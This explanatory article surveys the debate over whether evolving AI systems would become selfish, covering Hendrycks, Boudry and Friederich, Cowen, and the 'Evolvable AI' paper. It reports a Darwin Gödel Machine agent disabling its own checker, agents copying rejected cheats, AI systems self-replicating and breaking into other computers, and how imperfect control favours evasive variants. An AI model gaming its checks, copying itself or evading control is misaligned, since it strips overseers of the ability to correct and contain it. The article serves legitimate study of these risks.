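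OpenAI's experience shows why a narrow restriction might not slow research much. In August, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved other projects onto the freed processors, making up for about 85% of the drop.

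Some government rules have a similar weakness because they use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that this approach may stop working as developers use more compute to run models, especially when they feed the results back into in-house training. Regulators would then need a way to check whether a company's training loop had passed an agreed limit on self-improvement. Chen and colleagues found no method for doing this in the papers they surveyed.

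## Would evolving AI systems become selfish?

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose how candidates are scored, and the software they wrote does the copying. Some researchers expect competition between companies and countries to weaken that control, until the AI systems best at promoting their own spread crowd out the rest. Others compare AI development to dog breeding, which has produced many obedient animals.

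### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument for the first view is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The systems will vary because companies and armies will adapt them to different jobs. New systems will resemble older ones, even if developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments that worked. The systems that people find most useful, or hardest to do without, will spread furthest.

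Hendrycks then argues that this selection may shape AI more than its designers' wishes do. Companies that let AI make more decisions, with fewer checks, will move faster than their rivals. Even if some developers build cautious systems, less cautious ones will outcompete them. As a precedent, Hendrycks cites the move away from programs like Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's program followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers later gave up that transparency for neural networks that perform better. The example supports the claim that competition can erode a safety property, but it is weaker evidence about which habits will spread.

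The remaining premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Suppose one company's agent must never break the law, while a rival's agent must only avoid getting caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should usually do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, people will switch off an AI system less often if it has become essential to daily operations than if it is easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

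### Selfishness without a motive

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does not plan this, but behaves this way because its ancestors left more descendants than flukes that did not manipulate ants.

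An AI system can meet the definition in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control. Hendrycks also counts many cases in which an AI system automates a task and puts someone out of work. The definition would even cover a spreadsheet that replaces a clerk, so a system can be selfish in this sense without being especially dangerous.

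Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals often help others that can return the favour, but far more capable AI systems might gain nothing from our help. Animals also help their relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, a gene for helping spreads if:

r × B > C

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is how closely related the two animals are, B is the benefit to the recipient, and C is the cost to the helper. For two exact copies of a program, r is 1, so the benefit only has to exceed the cost. Between a program and a person, r is close to 0, so almost no benefit is large enough. This kind of selection would therefore make AI systems favour one another over people.

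Hendrycks thinks advanced AI systems might also become more moral through reasoning, but considers this unsafe to rely on. Moral truths would have to exist, be discoverable, and be good for people, and the systems would have to act on them.

These arguments about cooperation leave out one possibility, which is that people reward helpful systems by making more copies of them.

### The domestication reply

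The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop that possibility in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but those conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet the conditions because they vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring. Yet breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding, so this selection works against aggression.

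Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two senses of natural selection. It is easy to show that AI systems will undergo selection in the minimal sense. But the prediction that they will become selfish comes from the second sense, blind selection, in which nobody chooses which systems succeed.

They define domestication as human control over reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while controlling every copy.

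Market competition might still produce systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators cared about safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well, but they see no reason why either difference would reward selfishness. The comparison has another weakness, because an AI system that only appears useful may never cause an accident as obvious as a plane crash.

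A selfish AI system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its aims. Boudry and Friederich call this argument circular, because the system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. Their reply answers the worry about deliberate deception, but it doesn't cover cases like the Avida organisms, which had no aims and still evolved to stop copying themselves during a test.

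### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Most animals are close to the typical Darwinian case. Computer viruses are usually a marginal case because they copy themselves but rarely mutate.

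Boudry and Friederich also ask whether traits pass only from parent to offspring, how large the changes are, and whether an intelligent agent directs the process. This table applies some of these dimensions to AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine:

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian case | The two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with a few errors | Exact, except for deliberate edits |
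| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Sometimes large, since one bad edit can break a program |
| Reason for success | The variant's own features | Mostly its own features, with some luck on noisy tests |
| Source of new traits | Undirected mutation | Edits by a language model |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | People choose the score |

The two systems are close to the typical case in copying and in the reasons for success, and furthest from it in the last two rows. Boudry and Friederich think the direction of selection matters most for predicting selfishness. A breeder who rejects aggressive animals can keep aggression rare even if mutations are random.

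They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. But they suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such systems could still be dangerous if their plans ignored human interests.

### A request for a model

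The economist Tyler Cowen found the argument too informal for its conclusion. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen notes that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80% and asks for a formal model with two assumptions:

- At least at first, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, and most people don't want ruthless assistants.
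- People can offer AI systems something like an employment contract, which rewards them for good work. If the systems stop doing the work, people can stop investing in them.

In Harris's model of self-designing programs, people decide how much computing power each program receives. This covers part of the first assumption, but the model doesn't include contracts.

The earlier calculation for gaming agents and audits also helps to locate this disagreement. Suppose selfish systems spread faster than honest ones by a fraction b, unless people catch them, and people withdraw a share d of them in each generation. Selfish systems then become more common whenever:

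(1 + b) × (1 − d) > 1

Hendrycks expects b to be high because competition rewards systems with fewer scruples. He also expects AI systems to get better at evading control, which would lower d. Cowen's first assumption implies that b could be small or even negative, because users may prefer systems without selfish traits. Nobody has measured either number for AI systems in general use.

### Breeders and ecosystems

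In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the journal PNAS. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

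Their evidence includes Tierra, a virtual computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, in which small programs copied themselves. Copying errors supplied the mutations, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selection pressure was for fast copying. A shorter program has fewer instructions to copy, so the programs shrank over the generations. Some began to run other programs' copying code.

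These programs were parasites, since they could not reproduce without other programs. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that forms of immunity later appeared, as did hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites. Programs also began to recombine their code and eventually to cooperate.

Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve without intelligence or motives. It is weaker evidence about today's AI systems, because Ray's programs could copy themselves from the start and selection rewarded only copying. People build language models to do other work and decide which ones to keep.

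### Control that selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control can make the problem worse. Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the same way, an attempt to stop AI systems from copying themselves would favour any variant that could get around it.

Suppose a self-copying program makes 20 copies of itself in each round, then stops running. Defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the copies of a rare, evasive variant. On average, each ordinary program leaves 0.2 surviving copies, so that type dies out, while each evasive program leaves two, so its numbers double every round.

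Imperfect control can still work. If each program made only five copies, even the evasive variant would leave an average of 0.5 survivors per round and die out. Defenders need to keep that average below one for every variant, but they can't know in advance how evasive a new variant will be.

Müller and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their paper also proposes treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

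Complete central control would be hard to achieve with open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Developers can't recall copies already downloaded. A rule could still restrict future releases or stop agents from starting copies of themselves.

The paper also challenges the comparison with domestic animals. Breeding AI systems for intelligence might make them better at escaping, whereas breeding a cow for more milk doesn't. The risk could also arise before AI reaches superhuman intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite having no intelligence.

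### Boudry's objections and the authors' reply

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. For decades, developers have selected chess programs for greater skill, and the programs have become no harder to control. This is limited evidence about agents, though, because a chess program can only play chess.

Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a breeder. Müller and colleagues point out that companies may select for obedience while others select for different traits. A social platform might favour AI systems that hold users' attention, and criminals might favour systems that are good at attacking computers. With open-weight models, thousands of people can copy and change a system cheaply. Müller and colleagues consider this closer to ecology than to animal breeding.

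Boudry replies that many breeders with different aims are still breeders. Thousands of people shaped medieval dogs and crops without a central plan, and because they wanted different things, they did not all breed toward one type. In this view, an AI system that people design to be addictive is dangerous in the same way as a cigarette. That may be the right way to classify it, but it doesn't make the system less harmful or easier for one company to control.

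Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments in PNAS in July 2026, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that uncertainty is no reason to delay regulation when the possible harms include the collapse of society. They also say that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so even careful breeders could miss rare, catastrophic failures.

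They cite two studies as evidence that the danger is close. In a 2025 study, AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in a 2026 study, systems broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. But a system that can copy itself could start a lineage outside human control if its copies varied and passed on their differences.

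Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that excessive caution also causes harm, such as the extra deaths from air pollution when countries avoid nuclear power. Boudry also argues that breeders have always selected for outward traits, since for thousands of years they knew nothing about genes. Even so, Boudry supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

Szathmáry and Boudry still disagree about what would happen if such agents escaped. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI systems could replace or dominate people. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry mentions as an exception that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no defenders as intelligent as the attackers.

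One reader of Boudry's earlier essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI systems might likewise start out docile. How long they stayed docile would depend on how quickly they reproduced and how much docility slowed their spread.

### From breeding to ecosystem

*Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people take part in reproduction and in selection. The same two questions give a map for software:

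| | People decide what survives | Nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| **People or their software make the copies** | AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts that people pass on without much thought |
| **Variants copy themselves** | The Avida experiment, in which a test deleted fast copiers | Tierra |

Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem, because its search is open-ended and improves the agents' coding skills. Boudry disagrees, since people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry has the stronger case, because the agents can't change the program that picks the parents and scores the children.

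A system would move towards the ecosystem case if its variants gained control of their own copying, or if people stopped deciding which ones survived. For example, an agent might earn money, rent a server and start a copy of itself. People would still control selection if they reviewed every copy and could shut it down, but otherwise the copies that earned the most or were hardest to shut down would become more common.

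In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for this change by looking for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its memories, tools, code or other features persist in later versions.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Rewards, users or a need to avoid detection favour some variants over others.
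- It can reach outside resources, such as websites and cloud computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has the second, third and fourth properties, but so do many ordinary self-improving agents. Unsupervised copying and access to outside resources are therefore more useful warning signs. Rana and Singh would ban agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves on their own. They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry, which could help trace a harmful trait to the version where it first appeared.

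Ecosystem-like selection can also begin inside a loop that people control. In Vaid's experiment, some agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected those cheats. People set up the task and the review but did not choose which habits the agents picked up from one another.

### Harm from breeding alone

Harmful traits can arise even when people have complete control over copying. They can breed such traits deliberately, as they did with fighting dogs, or by accident. Boudry and Friederich mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

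AI loops have already produced something similar. A Darwin Gödel Machine agent disabled its own checker, which improved its chance of having offspring but went against its designers' interests. This fits Hendrycks's definition of selfish behaviour, even though people ran the loop. It doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "selfish", because nothing suggests that the agent had a drive to survive or dominate.

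Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success would not affect its future copies. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on weights, designs and training methods, not on whole systems trying to survive. Both arguments are weaker for loops that evolve agents, because a whole agent's score determines how many offspring it has. If fooling the scorer raises the score, deception can spread even if the agents have no motive to deceive. *Evolving Deception* doesn't show how strong this effect is, because its agents did not leave copies in proportion to their success.

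Judging agents only by their behaviour can also leave rare failures undetected. If an agent passes 1,000 tests without a catastrophic failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Over a million uses, that rate would mean about 3,000 failures. Dog breeders also had to judge animals by their behaviour, but their mistakes affected one litter at a time. A company can run thousands of copies of the same agent.
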